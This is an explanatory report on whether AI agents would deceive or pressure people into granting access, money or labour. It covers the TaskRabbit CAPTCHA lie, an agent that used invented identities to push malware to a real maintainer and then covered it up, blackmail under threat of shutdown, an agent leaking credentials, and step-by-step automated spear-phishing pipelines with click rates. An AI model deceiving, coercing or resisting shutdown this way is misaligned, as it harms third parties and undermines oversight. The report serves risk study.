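# How AI agents could manipulate people into giving them access, money and labour

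## What an AI agent would need people for

An AI agent is an AI model that is connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment, and that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four early agents using a design that is still common. An ordinary program sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes down some reasoning and names its next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to a running record and shows the model that record before the next step. This repeats until the agent gets stuck or reports that it has finished.

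People, as well as software, can block an AI agent's progress. Many things a task may require are controlled by a gatekeeper, a person who decides whether to grant access, money, labour or approval. Examples include the help-desk worker who resets passwords, the clerk who pays invoices and the volunteer who decides which changes go into a shared software project. Social engineering is getting a person to do something that helps an attacker by deceiving or pressuring them, rather than breaking a technical barrier. It usually needs a pretext, a false story that makes the request look legitimate, such as a caller's claim to be a colleague who cannot log in.

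According to IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, social engineering has been used in fraud and espionage for centuries and became prominent in computer security in the 1990s and 2000s, when specialists recognised that attackers could get into well-hardened systems by fooling their authorised users. The definitions in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, mostly concern tricking someone into revealing a password or other information. That is too narrow for AI agents, because a payment, an approval or an errand may be as useful to them as a password.

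### Why most goals make resources useful

An agent with a harmless goal can still need something that a person controls. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. He called this instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes acquiring tools and resources among these aims, for instance by earning money. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" to show how the same reasoning applies to survival.

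Part of this is provable. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now, let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that contains all of those plans plus whatever a new resource makes possible, and let $V(\pi)$ be how well plan $\pi$ serves the agent's goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the result, slightly simplified here:

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

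An agent that gains options can do at least as well as before, because it can ignore the new ones. But the gain may be zero, and the result holds only if the old options keep their value and getting the resource takes no time, money or effort. Resources held by other people tend not to meet these conditions. Asking takes time, and a person who receives an odd request may refuse it, warn a colleague or get the agent switched off, leaving it with fewer options than it started with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws a similar conclusion about money, energy and computing power, and concedes that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to assume that such resources help with any goal.

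An AI agent could need people for access, money and labour. Access covers accounts, passwords, permissions and approvals. Agents in 2023 often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so Kinniment and colleagues gave them working credentials for most tasks. Money buys computing power, software and other people's time. The same study put earning money, through freelance work or cybercrime, first among the abilities an agent would need to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. Labour covers whatever the agent cannot do or is not allowed to do itself, such as running an errand across town. In a well-known early test, GPT-4 got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. One kind of help can also lead to another. Access to a company's payment system is almost as useful to an agent as money, which it can use to hire people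 without deceiving them.

### From need to grant

Suppose an agent's task stalls because it needs a file in a system it cannot open. The agent chooses a target who can open the system and a pretext that fits that person's job. The exchange may take one message or fifty, and the agent has to answer any questions the target asks. If the agent succeeds, the target grants it something, such as a password, a payment or a click on "approve". The agent must then use what it has before anyone reverses the decision, because staff can reset a password, a bank can sometimes stop a payment and a software project can remove bad code.

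Most studies measure only one step in this chain, so their figures are easy to misread. An experiment that counts how many people open a link in a test message stops partway through the exchange. An experiment that measures whether people change an opinion after talking to a chatbot doesn't test whether they would give it access, money or labour.

The chances of success at each step also multiply. If, for illustration, each of the five steps after the need succeeds 80% of the time, about one attempt in three succeeds overall ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). An agent that tried ten people would then succeed at least once about 98% of the time if the attempts were independent. They would rarely be independent, though, because one suspicious recipient can warn the other nine. The agent's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it can repeat its attempts faster than people pass on warnings.

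### Incentives, persuasion and deception

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an AI system could influence a person during the exchange. Its examples come from inside an AI company, where staff work with the system every day.

Incentives change what a person stands to gain or lose by doing something, through rewards or threats. The system might promise an ambitious employee a large personal gain for loosening the security around it. Persuasion changes what the person believes or values, through good arguments or appeals to emotion and bias. An employee might come to think that the system has moral standing and that its restrictions are unjust to it, and then sincerely campaign for its release. Deception creates a false belief, either through a false claim or by leaving out something important. The system might ask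 for its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and falsely claim that it needs them for a safety evaluation.

In practice the levers overlap, as when a blackmailer invents the compromising material. Social engineering relies mostly on deception, because a pretext is by definition a false story, but judging any particular case still requires distinguishing incentives from deception. An agent that offers a fair wage for a plainly described errand is using an incentive and manipulating nobody. If it lies about who is paying or what the errand is for, the offer is a pretext.

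### Who is behind the deception

The same deceptive email can come from different situations. In criminal use, a person wants the money and uses the AI model as a tool. In task-driven deception, an agent deceives somebody while carrying out an operator's assignment, although nobody told it to. *Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such an agent, which invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. An agent might also have a goal of its own and deceive the people who assigned its work. Dassanayake and colleagues call a system misaligned when it acts autonomously towards a goal contrary to that of its developers or users.

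The usual classification of AI risks blurs the difference between task-driven deception and an agent's pursuit of a private goal. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report separates malicious use, where someone intends harm, from malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside intended parameters. Both would count as malfunctions, yet they call for different evidence. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Signals in the Noise*. One of their threat models is an agent that escapes its environment and gathers resources for itself, which in their judgement requires abilities that systems have not fully demonstrated. The other is an agent that an institution has deployed normally and that exceeds its instructions, which requires no new ability. Their example, which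 involved no secret goal or lie, is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

Evidence from criminals' use of AI models applies in part to agents. If a message written by a model gets a clerk to pay a false invoice, then models can write such messages and clerks can fall for them. The evidence about human susceptibility applies best, since the clerk sees the same email whether a criminal or an agent is behind it. The evidence about models' ability applies less well, because a criminal corrects the model's mistakes and supplies resources such as a bank account to receive the money. Kinniment and colleagues set an agent to obtain a consenting student's university login by phishing (sending deceptive messages to get the recipient to open a link, give credentials or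 run a file). The agent researched a different person with the same name and based its email on that person's life, a mistake a human fraudster would probably have noticed.

Crimes committed by people are no evidence of whether an AI agent would be willing to deceive, because a criminal has already decided to. The phishing test deliberately didn't measure willingness either. The agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and the overseers replaced its refusals with statements such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" because, as they stated, they wanted to know what the agent could do.

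To test whether agents are willing to overstep, researchers have to make a forbidden option available without telling the agents to take it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system for 2,800 tasks and looked for agents that acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what the work required. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, it estimated rates between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-like tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving another team's budget without approval. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Neither experiment included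 a live person to deceive, so the figures measure how often agents overstep in general. They also don't show that the agents had private goals. *Instrumental Choices* found that agents took shortcuts to complete the assigned task, and it found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

### Would agents try it, and would it work?

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI system would probably try to manipulate people, and would probably succeed unless there were defences designed to prevent it. In their account, the system would have a motive to try because, whatever its goal, it could pursue that goal better with fewer restrictions, and people control some of those restrictions. Security research repeatedly finds that people are the weakest point of protected systems, and an AI system used throughout a company talks to many of them. Models have also tried to manipulate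 people in tests. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement.

Experiments in which models matched or beat human persuaders suggest that an AI agent could manipulate people successfully. A model also has advantages that no human manipulator has. It does not tire, it can work on many people at once, and its training data probably include a large literature on how to manipulate. Staff at AI companies are in a hurry and often cannot check a technical claim themselves.

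The argument about motive is the better supported of the two, though its support comes largely from invented scenarios. The persuasion results concern debates, quiz answers and beliefs, which are very different from a clerk's decision to release a payment. The paper judged that the models of 2025 were not capable of advanced manipulation. A year later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

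Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain resources would help with most goals, and that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might have similar scruples. Thorstad's main target is the much larger claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he grants that ordinary people pursue money in ordinary ways. Talking a help desk out of a password is closer to ordinary money-seeking than to disempowering humanity. His argument therefore leaves open whether an agent would do it, but shows that the usefulness of passwords is not enough to conclude that it would.

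A capable agent might also not need to deceive the help desk, because it could hack its way in. The escapes from testing that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed earlier in 2026 happened during hacking tests, and *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) singled out the attempt to deceive real people as the new element in August. If software flaws are easy to find, breaking in may be quicker than talking to anyone, and it avoids the risk that the person being deceived becomes suspicious. This doubt about whether agents would need people is strong where the agent needs data or computing power, but weaker where it needs somebody's decision, such as a maintainer's approval or a manager's signature on a large payment. An agent could take over the approver's account instead, but that may also require deceiving someone.

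An agent can also get help honestly, by hiring people if it has a budget or asking for what it needs if it doesn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that when an approved procedure was available, agents used it to finish 95.7% of valid runs. Of the 83 shortcuts that a later audit confirmed, 74 came after the agent had first tried the approved procedure. When the experimenters blocked that procedure, the shortcut rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. So deception is most likely after an honest request has failed. Even with the procedure blocked, though, agents took no shortcut in more than four runs in five, and when GPT-5.5 faced a budget shortfall that it could not properly close, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

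Accounts and payments leave traces, too. Bollinger and colleagues list billing anomalies, unusual purchases of computing power and network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the strongest models. An agent that opens accounts under false names and moves money through them creates more records at every step. It is uncertain how much protection these records provide. Private companies hold many of the most useful ones, and outsiders see less when an agent runs on local machines. The risk of discovery deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account, and a trace found after a payment has left the bank comes too late to stop it.

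## Whether agents deceive people without being told to

The agents in the office and system-administration experiments described above had nobody to mislead. Only a few known cases involve a live person, and how much each case proves depends largely on what the operators told the agent beforehand. Deception is unprompted if the agent chose it without being told to deceive or given a hint to do so, and an agent that receives a false name with its task has had at least a hint. It also matters which steps a human carried out for the agent and whether the deceived person existed.

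### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case is from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested GPT-4 as an agent. OpenAI printed an excerpt from the transcript in its system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. The excerpt drew more attention than ARC expected, so ARC published the longer transcript as *The TaskRabbit example*.

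ARC, not the model, decided to involve a person and to use a false name. In its prompt, ARC gave the model an overall objective of autonomous replication and adaptation, which means keeping itself running and making copies of itself. ARC also told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening an account required solving a CAPTCHA, so the model's task was to hire a human to do it. For this, ARC supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with a balance of $250.

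ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed, described each page to it in text, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

The agent offered $20, and the worker it chose soon opened the account. But logging in brought up another CAPTCHA. The model then proposed delegating the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. The researcher deleted that step and wrote a new one saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The agent sent the worker a screenshot, the worker sent back the answer, and the website presented a second puzzle.

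The worker asked only at this point, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, so it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle five minutes later. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the agent had left a five-star review and a 10% tip, and the researcher ended the test rather than press the worker further.

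Nobody told the model to claim a disability, and the reasoning just before the lie was its own, so in that narrow sense the lie was unprompted. But the false name was a hint, and so was the task of getting past a check for bots. The test also shows little about how easily people comply. The worker had opened the account and solved one puzzle for ordinary pay before asking any question, so the lie preserved help the agent was already paying for. The test did show, in a single conversation, that a model could invent a plausible lie when an honest answer threatened its task.

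### The incident at Britain's AI Security Institute

The case from July 2026 is more serious, because the agent found its own targets and invented its own identities. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, recounts the worst run from AISI's technical report. It lasted 34.5 hours, and the agent used Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

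The agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional scenario, and coincidental matches led it to two developers and a small open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. One developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the range's network records, according to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would download and run the project's next release. It expected to get inside the network if the maintainer, who did not know about the test, accepted a change containing malicious code.

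The agent researched the developers, opened accounts under invented names and submitted a plausible bug fix that hid malware. It also wrote to both developers while posing as other invented people. Of the five files it transferred, two contained malicious code and the other three contained messages urging the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened the files.

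Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the code and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an unrelated user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. Willison (2026) reproduces the technical report's summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent planned to delay that comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also edited earlier posts, rewrote the record of its code changes and presented the malware as an accidental leftover. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it meanwhile replaced the malicious code with a new variant.

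The false endorsement nearly persuaded Demir, who told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had raised doubts about the warning. Demir did not realise that an AI agent was behind them. Running the code in an isolated environment resolved the doubts, and the maintainer closed the request. AISI staff found out on 28 July, when security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network.

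AISI's headline figures cover all unsanctioned actions, whether or not they deceived anyone. It catalogued 19 in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some of these actions deceived nobody, such as opening hidden network connections or leaving messages for other agents in a shared code repository. The sustained campaign against the maintainers took place in one run. In another, GitHub suspended an account that an agent had misused, and the agent appealed while posing as a human. The published accounts therefore describe at least two runs in which an agent tried to deceive people. The number would be higher if it included every account opened under a false name, though opening an account mostly involves filling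 in a sign-up form rather than dealing with a person.

Even one such run was new. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI compared the run with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of the same summer, neither of which involved deceiving people. The earlier deception that METR documented was aimed at automated graders.

### How much the test itself explains

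AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. It also had no monitor that could stop an action as it happened. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the story, but regarded attacks on real targets as "entirely unsurprising" given that lack and the missing filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents.

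Both are right about how the agent came to reach real people. Their argument explains less well why it chose deception, since an agent with an open connection can attack software without inventing people. But deceiving staff is a standard part of real hacking, so telling an agent to break into a network and letting it choose the method comes close to suggesting deception. Calling the deception "unprompted" therefore means less here than it would for an agent that handles invoices. Anthropic made the same distinction in September 2026, when it assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

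The task was also faulty. AISI gave agents on the harder range a prompt written for the easier one, and in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs that prompt prohibited the intended way in, leaving no permitted solution. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly found that agents took far more shortcuts once the approved procedure was blocked. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

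AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering. It explained that models trained to behave well had not clearly needed such instructions.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, attributed the behaviour more to the models themselves. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when they looked useful, although the companies had "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. This is compatible with Willison's view, because a model may be disposed to use any route that works, and that disposition is most likely to show in a permissive test.

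### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas". If it thought the maintainer was a scripted character in the exercise, using false identities was closer to playing a game than to lying to a person. In August AISI described the evidence about what the agent believed as mixed. Some of it was also second-hand, because the investigators read summaries of the agent's reasoning written by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model stopped summarising and refused to assist with plans involving social engineering, which AISI took as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive.

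Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, had access to Mythos 5's full reasoning and tested the question experimentally for AISI. When an agent works for many hours, its record grows too long for the model to read at once, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, with another AI model simulating the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate trials, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

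After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 trials with all 16 clarifications in place. Preparing a harmful action counted as continuing. So a mistaken belief about the maintainer does not explain the attack very well.

The model also gave poor arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In about a third it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which presupposes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the situation was fake. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let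 the model carry on, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive is simply to finish the assigned task.

A direct prohibition worked much better than facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the attack continued in 3 of 25 trials, down from all 25. That is still too many, but the drop suggests that the lack of such an instruction in July mattered a good deal, probably more than anything the agent believed about the maintainer.

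These results come from simulated reruns of one transcript, and a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of why it acts as it does. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

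Anthropic's analysis of its other incidents supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence without the preceding work, they were much more likely than the original agent to take them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in those incidents, so the cover-up in AISI's test stands out. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the invented identities in that test "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

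Training may be part of the cause. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and some training tasks are broken in ways that let a model collect the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then attacked the systems of uninvolved third parties, while before that training it did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but it doesn't establish that this caused the conduct of Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own Mythos 5 incident.

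### Whether other models would do the same

To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a way to attack uninvolved outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not trying.

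| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

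These rates count attacks on outsiders, which can happen without deceiving anyone. The researchers recorded invented identities and attempts to influence a human reviewer as separate stages. Opus 4.8, for example, created a false identity in 54 of 200 runs but reached the second stage in only 11. Both figures might have been higher if the model had run out of room to continue less often.

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but usually because it was too difficult, and a more capable successor may overcome that. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped its plan because it could not get an email account and a CAPTCHA blocked it from opening a GitHub account. ARC had set GPT-4 the same kind of obstacle three years earlier.

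Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often, so AISI's researchers don't attribute the improvement to alignment. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. Its September assessment found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of Anthropic's simulated replications, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

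GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to people it believed were real. AISI's researchers still count the attacks as a failure, because the model's instructions did not permit them whether the people were real or simulated, and because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated just as readily.

### Blackmail in simulations

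Before the AISI incident, the main evidence that models would act against people without being told to came from Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025. In the first, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and built the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The 84% blackmail rate mentioned earlier comes from a version in which the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

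In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers. In their version, the agent had an assigned goal and control of a company's email, and it learned that an executive intended to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded the situation was a test.

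The models chose to make threats without being told to, but the scenarios strongly encouraged it by giving them a compromising fact and ruling out milder options. The threat also relied on something true within the story, so in the terms used earlier, this blackmail is an incentive and not a deception. It is stronger evidence that models under pressure would coerce people than that they would lie to them.

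Anthropic has reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards resorts to blackmail in this evaluation. The scenario was famous by then, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5, a later model, treated a software maintainer in a way that a clean record on blackmail did not predict.

### Hannah Fry's agent

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis ran a looser experiment, which Fry published as a video in 2026. They gave an agent an email account, social media access, a payment card and about two weeks. The agent named itself Cassandra, or Cass. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) gives enough detail to separate what they told the agent to do from what it chose to do.

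The experimenters told Cass, an agent running an online shop for novelty mugs, that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it had not sold a mug by 9am. Cass sent a stream of messages and posts from real accounts to real people, pitched the Science Museum in London and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, but it sold nothing. In its message to the editor, the best documented of its pleas, Cass identified itself as an AI and said it faced deletion if it missed its deadline that morning. This was an emotional appeal, but it accurately described what Cass had been told.

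Cass came closest to deception earlier, when it was under no threat. Fry's team had asked it to report a pothole. It filed a complaint with the council, then went beyond the request by writing to Fry's member of parliament and signing the letter with Fry's name. Assistants often sign letters for the people they work for, so whether Cass was using a false identity or being overzealous depends on what Fry had authorised. Either way, an MP's office would have taken the letter as coming from Fry.

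Fry told the clearest lie in the experiment. The team had told Cass, the agent, to share nothing sensitive with an engineer called George. Fry posed as George and claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass handed over its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

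## Choosing targets and writing personalised messages

An agent that is prepared to deceive still has to find the right person and give them a reason to respond. The agent in AISI's test did this itself, researching two developers before it wrote to them. Human fraudsters do the same work for spear phishing, which is phishing written for one recipient using facts about them. Doing this work by hand takes minutes or hours per target, which limits how many people a fraudster can reach. Researchers have measured how much of this work AI models can do and how recipients react. People set the goal in all of these experiments, so the experiments do not test whether an agent would choose to deceive.

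### From an email address to a message

Preparing a personalised message has four stages: finding public facts about a person, summarising them, choosing who the message should appear to come from, and writing it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues automated all four to test the staff of a German university, starting with only their email addresses.

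Their program searched the web for each address and saved the text of the first five results. It found pages for 4,010 of the 7,741 staff, about half. A small AI model then extracted from each page only what concerned that person, since a staff directory may list dozens of others. A larger model merged the results into a short profile of the person's work, interests and affiliations. Another model used the profile to pick a sender likely to appeal to that person. It picked from a short list of invented outsiders, such as conference organisers and training providers. Finally, a model chose a topic, typically a conference, a seminar or a proposal to collaborate, and wrote the email.

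Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers put the cost at roughly $120, or $0.03 per email. They read every message before it went out, but removed only four.

A mistake at the first stage undermines the later ones. The agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested, for example, based its email on the life of someone who shared its target's name. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a similar tool for *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). It found correct and sufficient information about 88% of its targets and confused 4% with somebody else. However, those targets had told the researchers their university and field, which made it easier to rule out other people with the same name.

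None of these stages involves breaking into anything, and a salesperson might do all of them honestly. That makes it hard to tell when a model should refuse. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tested declined to write something labelled as phishing, but none refused to research a target. The researchers point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intentions.

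### Clicks at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment within the regular security training at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They measured the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. Of the staff who appeared on the web, 3,310 got an email personalised by the AI models. Another 100, chosen at random, got one written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. The researcher worked from the same kind of web search and the same list of senders, and had five minutes to read and two to write. Everybody else got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

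Recipients clicked on 3.9% of the generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by AI and 24.2% of those personalised by the human researcher. Who wrote the generic emails made little difference, with 4.1% of recipients clicking on the human-written one and 3.7% on the AI-written one.

The AI-personalised emails got roughly twice the click rate of generic emails sent to a comparable group. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the rate, but this overstates its effect because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who clicked less often on the same messages. The researchers also sent the generic emails to 600 people who did appear on the web, of whom 4.7% clicked on the password notice and 6.0% on the survey. Part of the gain over this group may come from the topic, because a conference invitation may be more tempting than a password reset,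 especially to staff who had seen similar password notices in training. The experiment didn't include a generic conference invitation, which would have separated the effect of the topic from that of personalisation.

The human researcher seems to have outperformed the models, but it is uncertain by how much. The human result comes from 99 delivered emails, all written by one skilled author, which got 24 clicks. With so few emails, the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

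More public information did not make people easier to deceive. Czybik and colleagues split the AI-personalised group by profile length and found click rates of 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and only 6.3% for long ones. They also compared the wording of the profiles and emails, and found that the model tended to repeat facts directly when it had few of them, but paraphrased and drifted towards other subjects when it had many. If that is why people with long profiles clicked less, a better model would remove this protection. But these people may also be warier, or get more unsolicited invitations than their colleagues. They clicked slightly less on the generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance.

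### Why another experiment found 54%

Heiding and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal in February 2026. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The control group got a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop, and 12% clicked. The second group got an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. The third group got emails that the AI tool researched and wrote alone, and 54% clicked. The fourth group got emails from the same tool, but the researchers could correct its work first, and 56% clicked.

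On the face of it, 54% and 10% are irreconcilable measurements of the same thing. The conditions, however, had little in common.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | paid volunteers, mostly students and researchers | university staff, who could not opt out |
| What they expected | "targeted marketing emails" | a phishing exercise in the coming weeks |
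| Starting information | university and field, given by the participant | email address |
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | mostly small models run locally |
| Sender | invented, at an outside address | invented, at an outside address |
| AI-personalised emails | about 25 without human help | 3,310 |
| Click rate for those emails | 54% | 10.0% |

Recipients' expectations probably matter most. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails tailored to them, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they may have seen opening a link as part of the study. The Braunschweig staff had received training material a week before the first email, with an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Even the crude control email had a higher click rate among the volunteers than its designers had predicted, which was below 5%.

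An audience more inclined to click can't explain the whole gap, because personalisation also increased clicks more in Heiding's study. The tool's emails drew between four and five times as many clicks as the control spam, while personalisation only doubled clicks at Braunschweig. Stronger models and better starting information probably helped Heiding's tool. The choice of sender is a less likely explanation, because both teams invented senders from outside the recipient's organisation, and the sender was the most common reason Heiding's participants gave for suspicion.

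Each group had only about 25 people, so chance could also have affected the results. A measured 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 71%, and the control group's 12% with a true rate of about 4% to 29%. The experiment is good evidence that the AI emails beat the spam, but only weak evidence of how large the difference is.

Both figures can be right. The 54% describes volunteers who expected tailored emails and got well-made ones, while the 10% describes staff who were on their guard and got less well-made ones. An agent writing to a stranger at work faces conditions closer to Braunschweig's, but the stranger has usually had no recent warning and the agent may be using a much better model. Both differences would raise the rate above 10%. Spam filters would lower it. The Braunschweig team had arranged for its emails to bypass the university's filter, although that filter flagged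 only one of 3,949 in a separate test.

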